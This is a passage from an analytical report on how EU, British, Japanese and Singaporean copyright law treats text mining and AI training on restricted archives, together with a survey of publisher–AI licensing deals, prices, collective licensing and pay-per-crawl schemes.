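Courts are still working out which reservations are valid. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court rejected a publisher's reservation against a news-monitoring company because the publisher's robots.txt files named only a few AI crawlers. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court held that a photo agency's ban on automated copying, written in ordinary language in its terms of use, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. Today's language models can read such terms, so a court might decide differently about a recent crawl.

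### What a subscriber may mine

Under the directive's introductory notes, lawful access includes access through a subscription, and a university's subscription covers the people attached to it. Text that anyone can read free online also counts. A researcher whose university subscribes to a newspaper archive can therefore rely on Article 3 to mine it, but not after the university cancels the subscription.

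Publishers' contracts often forbid mining. Article 7 makes such a term unenforceable against anyone relying on Article 3. It does not cover Article 4, under which a publisher can use the contract itself to reserve its rights. The same clause can therefore bind a company but not a university.

Even a university may struggle to copy a whole archive. Article 3 lets publishers protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases, as long as they do no more than necessary. A publisher that suspends an account after a few hundred downloads can call this a security measure, and the library then has to argue that the limit is excessive. If a technical lock prevents mining that Article 3 permits, the member state must ensure that researchers have a remedy, usually a complaint to an official body. Researchers have no general right to break the lock.

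Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences, asks the EU in *Key Issues* (2026) for a broad research exception that neither contracts nor technical locks can override. It wants the exception to have no commercial restriction, so that universities could work with companies. It also wants researchers to be able to publish the datasets they mined, because other scientists need them to reproduce results.

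Publishers reasonably worry about all three changes. A university pays for its staff and students to read an archive. If it could share the full text with a company, or post it online as a dataset, one subscription could replace many sales.

### Whether training counts as mining

The EU adopted the directive in 2019, before commercial chatbots built on large language models existed. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, described a continuing debate over whether the exceptions cover generative AI. If they don't, a European developer would need a licence even for text on open pages whose owners never objected.

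German courts have reached different results on different facts. In the Hamburg case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of image links and captions, for downloading one of his photographs to check that it matched its description. He lost in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, when the court accepted that the mining exceptions covered the download. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that the exception did not apply because this copying went beyond analysis.

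The two rulings can both be right, because LAION copied a picture to analyse it, whereas the Munich court considered text that remained inside a finished model. A developer could then rely on the exception for most of its corpus and still infringe copyright in the passages its model can reproduce.

*Like Company v Google* will probably settle more of this. Like Company runs free Hungarian news portals and accuses Google of using its articles to train and operate the Gemini chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a separate European right over the online use of news. That right lasts only about two years from publication,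 so the case is about recent news rather than archives.

A Budapest court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union in April 2025, and Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing indicates that Google trained on Like Company's articles, but he answers them anyway, partly with provisional views. He thinks training involves copying protected works, but that the mining exception generally covers that copying. He also concludes that training under Article 4 passes the three-step test, which limits all European copyright exceptions. Under that test, an exception must apply only to a special case, must not conflict with the work's normal exploitation, and must not unreasonably harm the owner.

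Scholars reach this result by different arguments. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training is not copying, because the model encodes statistical patterns rather than an author's expression, and that Article 4 is therefore only a fallback. The difference matters to publishers because, if training is not copying, an opt-out can apply only to the earlier step of downloading the text, whereas on Szpunar's view a valid opt-out also covers the training itself.

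The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, which no competition authority has found. If he is right, the opt-out gives small publishers a right to refuse that they cannot afford to use. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* raises the opposite concern, that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service while the problems of creators' consent and pay remain.

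### Paywalls and the code of practice

The opinion is clearer about paywalls. Szpunar advises that a chatbot can infringe a publisher's rights if it reaches an article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Rijo reports that unlawful access includes getting round a block on bots. Otherwise, in Szpunar's view, the chatbot's answer infringes only if it reuses the article's wording or form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles have implicitly licensed this use, an argument that OpenAI is making in New York.

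These passages concern live answers, but the same reasoning should apply to training. Article 4 covers only lawfully accessible works, so a developer who bypasses a hard paywall would have no exception to rely on, whether or not the publisher had opted out.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, including the opt-outs. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies meet the Act's requirements. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise that their crawlers will not circumvent effective technical protections and will respect restrictions imposed by paywalls and subscription models. They also promise to follow robots.txt and to keep their crawlers away from websites that authorities have identified as persistent, commercial-scale infringers, which should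 rule out the best-known shadow libraries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

The paywall promise covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has someone run for it, so it does not clearly cover a ready-made dataset such as Common Crawl's, which contains subscriber articles. It is also unclear whether a crawler breaks the promise by saving an article that a soft paywall failed to hide.

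### Pressure to change the European rules

Neither side is satisfied with the 2019 compromise. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted on 10 March to urge new rules protecting creative works from AI training. CEPA, a think tank, says the Parliament is exploring whether to force AI developers to license protected content, while Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, insists that the mining exception covers training.

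The Commission then asked for views from 29 September to 3 November 2026. Its *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* covers subjects including generative AI, licensing and research. Europeana Foundation's *Copyright office hours* (2026) told museum and library staff that the answers might lead to a new copyright reform. Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the Commission is considering only "targeted" changes, so a complete rewrite of Articles 3 and 4 seems unlikely.

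One likely subject is how owners opt out. Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard and that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Technology companies are wary of legally required opt-out mechanisms. Wham (2026) argues in *Copyright & AI*, published by a project of the industry association CCIA, that mandatory tools could be ineffective and make AI development harder and more expensive, and prefers international standards. A registry could help a small developer, who would check one list instead of millions of sites. But it would add nothing to a newspaper's hard paywall, which already blocks access to the text.

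Forced licensing could in principle open locked archives, but another opinion by Szpunar, on a Belgian law that makes online platforms negotiate with press publishers, suggests that European law would limit it. He accepts supervised negotiations, provided the publisher can still refuse and both sides are free to walk away without a contract, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). The case is not about AI, but if the judges agree with him, a law that made newspapers license their archives to developers would be hard to defend.

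### Britain's research-only exception

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the 2019 directive, so it has neither Article 3 nor Article 4. Section 29A of its copyright statute, dating from 2014, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. A contract term that forbids this is unenforceable. The researcher may not pass the copies to anyone else or use them for another purpose without permission.

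Unlike Article 3, section 29A is open to researchers who do not belong to an institution. But it does not help commercial developers, even with an open web page whose owner has never objected. It also covers only copyright, while the EU's mining exceptions extend to the separate database right that both Britain and the EU recognise. This right protects a substantial investment in assembling a collection and can apply even when the contents are out of copyright. A British researcher who wanted to mine a commercial database of nineteenth-century newspapers would therefore need another exception or a licence.

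The government has tried twice to widen the exception:

- In June 2022, it announced an exception for mining for any purpose, with no opt-out. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and a minister said in February 2023 that the plan would not go ahead.
- In December 2024, it proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4, combined with more disclosure by AI companies. It received about 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online form, 3% supported its preferred option, and 88% wanted developers to get a licence in every case.

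These percentages measure how strongly creators mobilised rather than what the public thinks, but that mobilisation still had an effect. The House of Lords repeatedly tried to add copyright protections to a data bill in 2025, and the final act required the government to report on AI and copyright within nine months. The government's report, published in March 2026, said that it no longer had a preferred option, and Section 29A still applies.

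Supporters of widening Britain's mining exception argue that developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court also held that Stability's finished model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store the photographs. A strict rule can thus push development abroad without earning British authors anything. Creators reply that the loophole for foreign training should be closed, and that an opt-out puts the burden on millions of individuals who never agreed to the copying.

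### Japan and Singapore

Baack and colleagues group Japan with the EU among the places that allow training under certain restrictions, but Japan's restrictions are looser. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits copying when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings that a work expresses, and lists data analysis as an example. Commercial developers can use the exception, copyright owners cannot opt out, and the text contains no general requirement of lawful access.

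The main limit on Japan's Article 30-4 is that it does not cover copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. It adds that if a site blocks AI crawlers and there is reason to expect its owner to sell the content as a dataset, getting round the block to copy that content may also be excluded. This gives newspapers a motive to package their archives for AI developers, because selling a dataset strengthens their legal claim against copying it for free. The guidance does not bind judges, and Article 30-4 does not override contract terms or the separate rules on breaking technical locks.

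Three large newspaper companies, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025. The cases mainly concern articles that Perplexity reproduced in its answers. Readers of those answers may well enjoy the articles' expression, so Article 30-4 is a weaker defence there than for training.

Singapore's exception, in sections 243 and 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, is the most favourable of the four to a commercial developer who has paid for access. It covers computational data analysis for any purpose and lists training a computer program to recognise images as an example. Section 187 voids contract terms that exclude or restrict such analysis, a protection companies don't have under Article 4 or Japanese law.

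But Singapore is also strict about lawful access. The statute gives two examples of people who lack it: someone who circumvented a paywall, and someone who breached a database's terms of use, not counting terms that section 187 makes void. It is unclear whether section 187 voids a clause that bans bulk downloading. A developer would argue that it does, because the clause indirectly restricts analysis. The publisher would argue that the clause protects its servers and applies to every subscriber, whatever their purpose.

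### One archive, three applicants

Suppose a newspaper sells online subscriptions to its issues from 1950 to 2000, all still in copyright. Its terms forbid mining, and its website carries a valid machine-readable opt-out. A university, a start-up and a large AI company each buy an ordinary subscription. The university wants to study how language changed, and the two companies want to train models they will sell.

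| Place | University | Start-up and large company |
|---|---|---|
| EU | May mine under Article 3, whatever the contract says | Need a licence, because the publisher has opted out |
| Britain | May mine under section 29A, whatever the contract says | Need a licence, because the purpose is commercial |
| Japan | May mine unless this unreasonably harms the publisher, but the contract may forbid it | Same rule, with more risk if the publisher sells its archive as a dataset |
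| Singapore | May mine what the subscription opens, and the ban on mining is void | Same rule |

In all four places, the publisher can refuse to sell a company a subscription, as Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's content to ROSS. It can also show one page at a time and limit downloads, so copying fifty years of issues would take years. In Europe and Britain, the university has a better legal position than the companies, but it faces the same download limits unless it can show they are excessive.

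The statutes treat the start-up and the large company alike, but in practice the large company can pay for a licence that includes the files in bulk and choose where to train. The start-up could copy the files in Singapore, where its subscription would be enough, but taking the corpus home to Germany would mean copying it again under German law. If the large company signed the EU's code of practice, it has promised that its crawlers will not bypass the paywall.

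Neither company can safely get copies through the university. In Britain, section 29A bars the university from handing over its copies. In the EU, the university may keep them only for scientific research, although a company can take part in a genuine research partnership. The harder case is a university that trains a model under Article 3 and then licenses it to a company. Publishers see this as data laundering. Universities answer that a research exception is of little use if nobody can apply the results.

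### Legal deposit, lost books and old paintings

National libraries hold much of the text that newspapers and publishers do not sell, but the legal deposit rules under which they receive it also restrict its use. In Britain, regulations from 2013 keep digital deposits in reading rooms, allow only one reader at each library to view a given work at a time, and bar readers from taking digital copies away. Even a researcher otherwise protected by section 29A therefore has no practical way to mine the collection from outside.

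Publishers have good reasons to insist on this. They must give deposit libraries their work without payment, and a library that served the whole country online would compete with their sales. Libraries reply that analysing a million books with software in a secure room does not reduce anyone's sales. Norway's Mímir project shows that the law can allow such analysis.

The 2019 directive offers a separate route for out-of-commerce works, which the public can no longer obtain through normal commercial channels. A library, museum or archive with such a work in its collection may get a licence from a body that represents authors and publishers of that type of work. The licence also covers works whose copyright owners never joined the body. If no sufficiently representative body exists, an exception lets the institution put the work online without a licence. The use must be non-commercial, the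 institution must publicise its plans at least six months ahead, and copyright owners can withdraw their works at any time.

This could help with the 1980 newspaper on microfilm if no one can find all the owners of its rights. It does not help with the archive in the example above, because a newspaper that sells its back issues online is keeping them in commerce. The non-commercial condition applies to the library, not to later readers of its site, so once the library has put a work on an open page, a company might be able to mine it under Article 4 unless the owner objects. This could make owners more likely to withdraw their works.

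Under Article 14 of the directive, a faithful photograph of a work of visual art that is out of copyright gets no new copyright unless the photographer made creative choices of their own. The position in Britain appears to be similar after a 2023 decision by the English Court of Appeal. Museums can therefore no longer rely on copyright to control copies of a seventeenth-century painting, though they can still keep high-resolution files behind a login wall or sell them under contract. Article 14 covers only visual art, so it does not apply to scans of old newspapers, and the database right may still protect those collections.

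### Geoblocks and Anne Frank's diary

Copyright in a work can expire decades earlier in one country than in another, and a library that puts the work online may reach readers in both. The EU's highest court ruled on this problem in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026). Parts of Anne Frank's manuscripts are protected in the Netherlands until 2037 but are in the public domain in Belgium and many other countries. In 2021, a group of Dutch and Belgian institutions published a free scholarly edition on a website that blocks visitors from countries where the copyright continues. Other visitors have to click a box to declare that they are in a permitted country.

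The Anne Frank Fonds, the Swiss foundation that owns the copyright, sued because a Dutch reader could get round the block with a VPN, a service that makes a visitor appear to be somewhere else. According to TorrentFreak's *Adviser of EU’s Highest Court Backs VPN Neutrality*, the foundation essentially argued that a work should not be online at all unless the block is impossible to bypass. The Dutch Supreme Court saw the danger that, if this argument were right, one country's copyright could in practice keep a work off the internet everywhere.

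In July 2026, the court held that a geoblock is enough if it is "state of the art", even though a VPN can defeat it. Judges have to weigh how well the block works, what it costs, and whether another measure would interfere less with people who are entitled to read the work. The court found that stricter barriers, such as passwords or access only at library terminals, would probably go too far, because they would also shut out readers in countries where the work is out of copyright. Dutch judges still have to decide whether this block is state of the art. If it is not, the institutions that published the edition are responsible, not the VPN provider.

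The court gave the declaration box no weight as a protection because the box depends entirely on the visitor's honesty. By the same reasoning, robots.txt is probably not an effective technical measure in Europe either, though it still works as an opt-out under Article 4.

The ruling is mainly good news for archives. A library can publish a book online that is out of copyright in the library's own country without first checking its copyright status in all 27 member states, as long as it blocks visitors from those where it knows, or ought to know, that the book is still protected.

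The ruling makes it riskier for developers to bypass geoblocks. European law protects effective technical measures against deliberate circumvention, and the court has now confirmed that a good geoblock can count as such a measure. The court called VPNs lawful tools, but it did not decide whether using one to reach a blocked work is itself unlawful, because nobody had sued a visitor. A developer in Belgium may copy the manuscripts freely, but one in Amsterdam who uses a VPN would be copying a work that is still protected there, and would find it hard to claim lawful access.

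## The market record: who licenses restricted text, at what price and on what terms

In Europe, a university may mine a newspaper archive it subscribes to, but a company that wants to train a commercial model on the same archive usually needs the publisher's agreement. Publishers and AI developers have been signing such agreements since 2023. Most are private, so the evidence comes from announcements, leaks, company accounts and a few court filings. Prices are the least documented part.

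### How deals come to light

News emerged at the end of November 2026 that Condé Nast, the owner of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, had signed a multi-year licence with Meta. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that the departing chief executive told about 5,000 people about the deal at an internal meeting. The price is unknown.

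Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, logs publicly known deals in his newsletter, Media & the Machine. His *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) listed 91 as of June 2026. News publishers were the sellers in 48, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24, almost double the number for Microsoft or Meta. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If that guess is right, there are several thousand unannounced licences. The log probably over-represents news, because newspaper companies like to tell shareholders about new income, while data brokers have no such reason to announce deals.

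Prices usually come from press reports or have to be worked out from company accounts. Dotdash Meredith, the magazine publisher now called People Inc., never announced what OpenAI pays it. But its licensing revenue rose by $4.1 million in one quarter of 2024, and an executive at its parent company attributed "the lion's share" of the rise to OpenAI. Four such quarters come to about $16 million, the annual minimum given in Media & the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*. In the third quarter of 2026, People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue and named both Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, so outsiders cannot separate out the AI revenue.

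Estimates for the whole market are less reliable still. After logging 34 deals, Kelly estimated in Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking* that AI companies were paying an average of $24 million per publisher, or $816 million a year. The total is the average multiplied by 34, but most sellers have not published a price, so it must rest partly on estimates. The average is also far above the $1 million to $5 million a year that OpenAI was offering news organisations, according to a 2024 report cited by Press Gazette. A few very large deals probably raise the average.

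Court filings add a few details, such as Meta's abandoned plan to license books. The contracts that companies did sign mostly stay sealed.

### What the buyers get

The table lists some of the best-documented deals. Most of the news figures come from press reports collected by Press Gazette. The Wiley figure comes from Quartz (2026), and the book price comes from Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). Reddit disclosed its figure in the prospectus for its 2024 share sale.

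| Seller and buyer | What the buyer gets | Reported price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Current and archived articles | Over $250 million in total | Five years |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Archived articles and retrieval of new ones | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | Articles for training, plus summaries and excerpts in products | $20–25 million a year | Several years |
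| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI, 2024 | Articles for training and live answers | At least $16 million a year | Several years |
| Reddit and all its data customers, early 2024 | Users' posts | $203 million in total | Two to three years |
| Informa and Microsoft, 2024 | Academic publications | Over $10 million, then annual payments | To 2027 |
| Wiley and an unnamed company, fiscal 2024 | Academic and professional books | $23 million | Not disclosed |
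| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | Selected older non-fiction, for training | $5,000 per book | Three years |

News publishers license archives for training models, articles for chatbots to consult when answering, or both. *Le Monde* let OpenAI train on its journalism in 2024, but its 2025 agreement with Perplexity covers only use in chatbot answers. The *Financial Times* licensed both paywalled and free content to help OpenAI train its models, according to CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions*. The news agency AFP gives the French developer Mistral all its text stories in six languages for use in a chatbot.

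Outsiders often cannot tell whether a buyer has paid to train on content or to show it in real time. Davies writes that the deals Meta signed in December 2025 bring publishers' content into Llama, its language model. Press Gazette describes the same deals as a way to add real-time content to Meta's assistant, which need not involve training.

Reddit does not own its users' posts, and the law professor Matthew Sag argues that Google and OpenAI are paying it for access rather than for copyright permission. He also sees OpenAI's agreements with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer as payment for access to paywalled articles and permission to summarise them. If he is right, publishers are partly selling access past their paywalls, and that access would keep some of its value even if every court held that training is fair use.

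Academic publishers have earned a lot from AI relative to the attention they get. They are often a developer's only lawful source of a complete copy of the text. Informa, which owns the journal publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million of AI-related revenue in 2024, according to Quartz. Microsoft's first payment was only a little over $10 million, so most of the money must have come from other customers. Wiley followed its $23 million deal with another worth $21 million.

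Book publishers have moved more slowly, partly because they often need the author's consent. HarperCollins asked each author whether to opt in, and split the $5,000 equally with those who did. The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* describes the offer to Alice Robb, the author of a 2018 book about dreams. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, had doubts about the equal split but thought the price fairly attractive. She was also pleased that HarperCollins called the deal a one-off rather than a precedent.

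The table leaves out non-cash payments. The website Axios got OpenAI's software for its staff, as well as money that it used to open four local newsrooms. Many other publishers receive software or technical help. A headline price that includes such benefits may overstate what the buyer spends.

### Why training is fading from the deals

By September 2026 Kelly's log had grown to 99 deals. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports Kelly's finding that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50%. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the drop may be smaller than it sounds. Kelly's counts of deals for live access, links or attribution show the change more clearly: 2 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. In June Kelly projected 34 for 2026, out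 of 36 deals in all.

Developers have good reasons to prefer paying for live articles over archives. No training corpus contains this morning's news, and a chatbot without access to it gives outdated answers. Archives matter less, at least in English. In the Swiss training experiments, removing more than a thousand news sites made no measurable difference to a small model's general scores. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) discuss this low marginal value as a likely objection to new data markets. Sag puts the contribution of any single book or post at approximately zero, even though the corpus as a whole is very valuable.

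Two federal judges have found training on books to be fair use. Sag sees a stronger case for buying a licence for live answers, which are more likely to quote an article or paraphrase it closely. Google took almost exactly this position in a June policy paper. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the company wants training on publicly available web data to stay legal and is testing ways to pay sites whose content keeps its AI answers fresh and factual.

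Sellers have reason to prefer live use because they can charge for it repeatedly, whereas a training deal usually means one large delivery of files for a lump sum. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) argues that such deals are unlikely to become regular income, because buyers have paid for them out of strategic budgets and investors' money rather than profits. A follow-up on the same site advises academic publishers to charge when a model consults an article.

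Licensing for training has not disappeared, though. In June 2026, Google was reportedly seeking broader permissions from publishers, including the right to train on their content, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). A company already paying for live articles can probably add training rights for little extra, which would remove a legal risk. Kelly doesn't think licensing for training is finished either.

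In November 2026, Anthropic became the last large American developer to sign a public news licence, with the Associated Press. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, links the deal to election night, which suggests that Anthropic wanted current information more than old stories.

This trend does little for locked archives. A licence for live answers covers what a newspaper publishes from now on, and even the training licences probably cover mainly text the publisher already holds in digital form. Someone would still have to pay to scan a 1980 newspaper that survives only on microfilm.

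### How a direct licence works

Under a direct licence, the publisher either sends the buyer files in bulk or provides an API, an interface through which the buyer's software can request articles. The buyer gets the full text, including subscriber-only articles, without menus or adverts. Sag notes that an API is more reliable than scraping, which can break when a site changes its design. A developer might therefore pay for articles that its crawler could have collected for free.

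Training, displaying excerpts and consulting articles for live answers are separate permissions in a licence, and a publisher can price each one separately. Most licences that companies have described are non-exclusive, so the publisher can sell the same archive again. *The Atlantic* has licensed its archive to both OpenAI and ProRata, a start-up that runs an AI search engine. Informa's agreement with Microsoft limits how much text the AI may quote word for word, and HarperCollins obtained a similar limit for its authors.

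Payment can be fixed, variable or both. Axel Springer's $25 million deal with OpenAI combines a one-off payment for training with variable payments. People Inc. gave Meta what one of its executives called an "all-you-can-eat" licence for a flat fee, whereas its agreement with Microsoft pays per use. The British publisher Reach also licensed its content to Amazon on a pay-per-use basis. A flat fee protects the publisher if the chatbot rarely consults its articles, but the publisher earns nothing extra if the chatbot becomes popular.

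When a licence for live answers ends, the publisher turns off the feed and the use stops. Training is harder to undo because developers have no reliable way to remove one publisher's contribution without retraining the model. Public descriptions of the deals rarely explain what happens to trained models when a licence ends. A contract could require the developer to retire any model trained on the text, but few developers would accept that risk. It seems more likely that the developer must stop using the text for new models but can keep finished ones in service. In that case, the publisher's bargaining power depends on whether the developer wants the same text for its next model.

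### What a trillion tokens would cost

HarperCollins' licence is unusual because it has a price per book, which makes it possible to estimate the price of text. A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take 7.5 million books. At $5,000 each, they would cost $37.5 billion. At 75,000 words per book, a trillion tokens would cost $50 billion. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size Sag gives for Meta's Llama 3, would cost more than $560 billion at the lower rate.

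Other prices for the same books would be far lower. Anthropic's settlement with authors came to about $3,000 per book, or $22.5 billion per trillion tokens. Buying 7.5 million second-hand books at an illustrative $10 each would cost $75 million, plus scanning.

The calculation shows that nobody could build a whole modern training corpus at HarperCollins' price, but licensing books may still be practical. Microsoft offered that price for a limited number of titles and would surely have asked for a discount on millions. Developers also don't need every token to come from a licensed book. One could license 10,000 good books for $50 million, about what Meta may be paying News Corp each year. But those books would make up less than one ten-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and the training experiments provide little evidence on whether such a small share would improve a model.

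The price per token in The New York Times' deal with Amazon depends on what the fee covers. Sag calculates that the newspaper would need about 316,000 years to write 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 47 million tokens a year. If Amazon's $20–25 million a year paid only for new articles, the price would be over $400,000 per million tokens. If it also covers everything since 1928, about 4.6 billion tokens, the price falls to around $5,000 per million tokens for each year of the licence. HarperCollins' price on the same basis, spread over three years, is $12,500. Amazon's fee also pays for excerpts in Alexa and other products, so neither Amazon figure is a price for training alone.

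The Amazon licence is worth about 1% of the *Times*'s annual revenue. Kelly points out that such income is almost all profit, since the newspaper has already paid for the journalism.

### Collective licences

Negotiating a separate contract with every publisher is slow, and developers will never find it worthwhile for most websites. Under a collective licence, one organisation instead offers the works of many owners for a single fee and divides the money among them, as ASCAP does for American songwriters.

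Sag argues that collective licensing cannot work for training. ASCAP knows roughly which songs people play, so it can pay each songwriter accordingly, but developers cannot trace which documents in a corpus shaped a particular answer. A licensing organisation would therefore have to divide the money more or less equally. If developers paid $1 billion a year and a billion people had written something in the corpus, each would be owed a dollar a year, the smallest direct deposit ASCAP makes.

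Live answers avoid that difficulty because the software can record which pages it consulted. The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit formerly called the RSL Collective, started with them. Its first customer is Yahoo, which signed in November 2026 for its AI search engine, Scout. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee that rises with revenue, but neither side has disclosed the sum. Deck (2026), summarising that report for Nieman Lab, writes that a publisher's share depends on how the software uses its content and whether the answer credits it. An article used only to check a fact might earn less than one the software displays.

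The ILC licensing collective had more than 3,000 media brands as sellers at its launch, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*. None of the leading model developers has joined as a buyer. On the day of the Yahoo announcement, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That estimate comes from an economic model and is weak evidence of what companies will agree to pay.

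Other collective schemes seem to have paid out little so far. More than 500 publications have signed with ProRata, which promises them half the revenue from answers that use their work. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata had not yet paid them. The News/Media Alliance lets its 2,200 members opt in to agreements with ProRata and with Bria, which develops image-generating AI and is building a product for text. *Can content licensing marketplaces level the playing field?* (Duque, 2026) reports that Publishers' Licensing Services has opened a collective scheme in Britain.

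### Tolls, licence files and marketplaces

Pay-per-crawl lets a publisher charge an AI developer without a contract between them. The site's server, or an intermediary such as Cloudflare, answers a crawler's request with HTTP status code 402 and a price. If the crawler's operator accepts, the intermediary delivers the page and collects the money. Cloudflare opened its version in mid-2025, and start-ups such as TollBit offer similar services.

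Chen and colleagues found that some sites respond to crawlers by demanding payment. That doesn't show that crawler operators paid, and none of these companies has published a total for what developers pay.

At an illustrative one cent per page, the 2.1 billion pages in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl would have cost $21 million. A rich company could manage that, but Common Crawl could hardly afford it every month. If per-page fees became normal, smaller developers and university researchers, who rely on Common Crawl's free copies, would probably lose more than companies with their own crawlers.

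Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a machine-readable format for licensing terms. The site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence file, whose terms can include credit, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an answer uses the page. This lets the owner offer terms to every crawler at once, which suits a small site with no one to negotiate. Compliance is voluntary, as with the rest of robots.txt.

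Microsoft launched its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers offer their content there and get paid when an AI product uses it. Microsoft was the first buyer, for Copilot, and Yahoo has since begun to join. The Associated Press is among the sellers, and its chief revenue officer told Digiday that the marketplace was "still experimental". Amazon is reportedly considering a similar marketplace.

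A marketplace run by an AI company is convenient, but its owner has an interest in low prices. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says publishers are in a double bind in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). AI answers reduce their traffic, so they need licensing income, and they increasingly have to earn it through the companies that reduced their traffic. Independent start-ups are an alternative, but Radsch warns that one of the large AI companies could buy them.

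### SPUR

Publishers have also tried to organise. The owner of Dotdash Meredith made an early attempt to build a bargaining coalition, but it collapsed because the members' business interests conflicted, CJR reported in 2024. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian*, Sky News and *The Telegraph* founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. SPUR has lasted longer, perhaps because it does not try to negotiate a common price.

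Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reports that more than 40 publishers joined SPUR in October, including the *Times*, *The Economist* and *The Atlantic*. That brought the coalition to over 80 members in more than 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

SPUR's main product so far is the Content Telemetry Standard, a common way for AI agents to record and report which articles they use. Radsch found that publishers negotiate without knowing how often a chatbot uses their work or what that use earns. With a reliable log, a publisher could ask to be paid by use and check the amount. The standard will help only if AI companies agree to report, and the SPUR members' public statements do not name any that have.

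SPUR also has to be careful about competition law, because rival publishers who jointly set a price risk being accused of price-fixing. Steptoe's *Hot Issues at the Intersection of AI, Antitrust and Intellectual Property* raises this danger about licensing pools in general. Agreeing a technical standard is much safer than agreeing a price.

### Is this a working market?

Publishers say licensing is practical. AI companies have signed about a hundred public deals, and even Anthropic, which long relied on fair use, now pays for news. Publishers also argue that developers don't need to license the whole internet, because a manageable number of licences would cover professionally written work, and that large AI companies can afford them. A court that accepts this argument may treat unpaid training as lost income for publishers.

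The record partly supports that claim. Developers clearly pay for live news and for bulk access to text that a paywall or an API controls. The evidence of a market in permission to train is much weaker. Many licences bundle training with other things, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the price is for training. Developers may also pay some publishers to avoid being sued. According to Tobitt, OpenAI has around 20 deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits.

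The deals could also harm competition among AI developers. Lemley and Noti-Victor, two law professors, suggest that large companies may be paying for text they could lawfully use for free, because this establishes a norm of payment that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. They call this anticompetitive acquiescence. ProMarket's *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026) replies that content owners have little incentive to sue small start-ups, so the norm would rarely be enforced against them.

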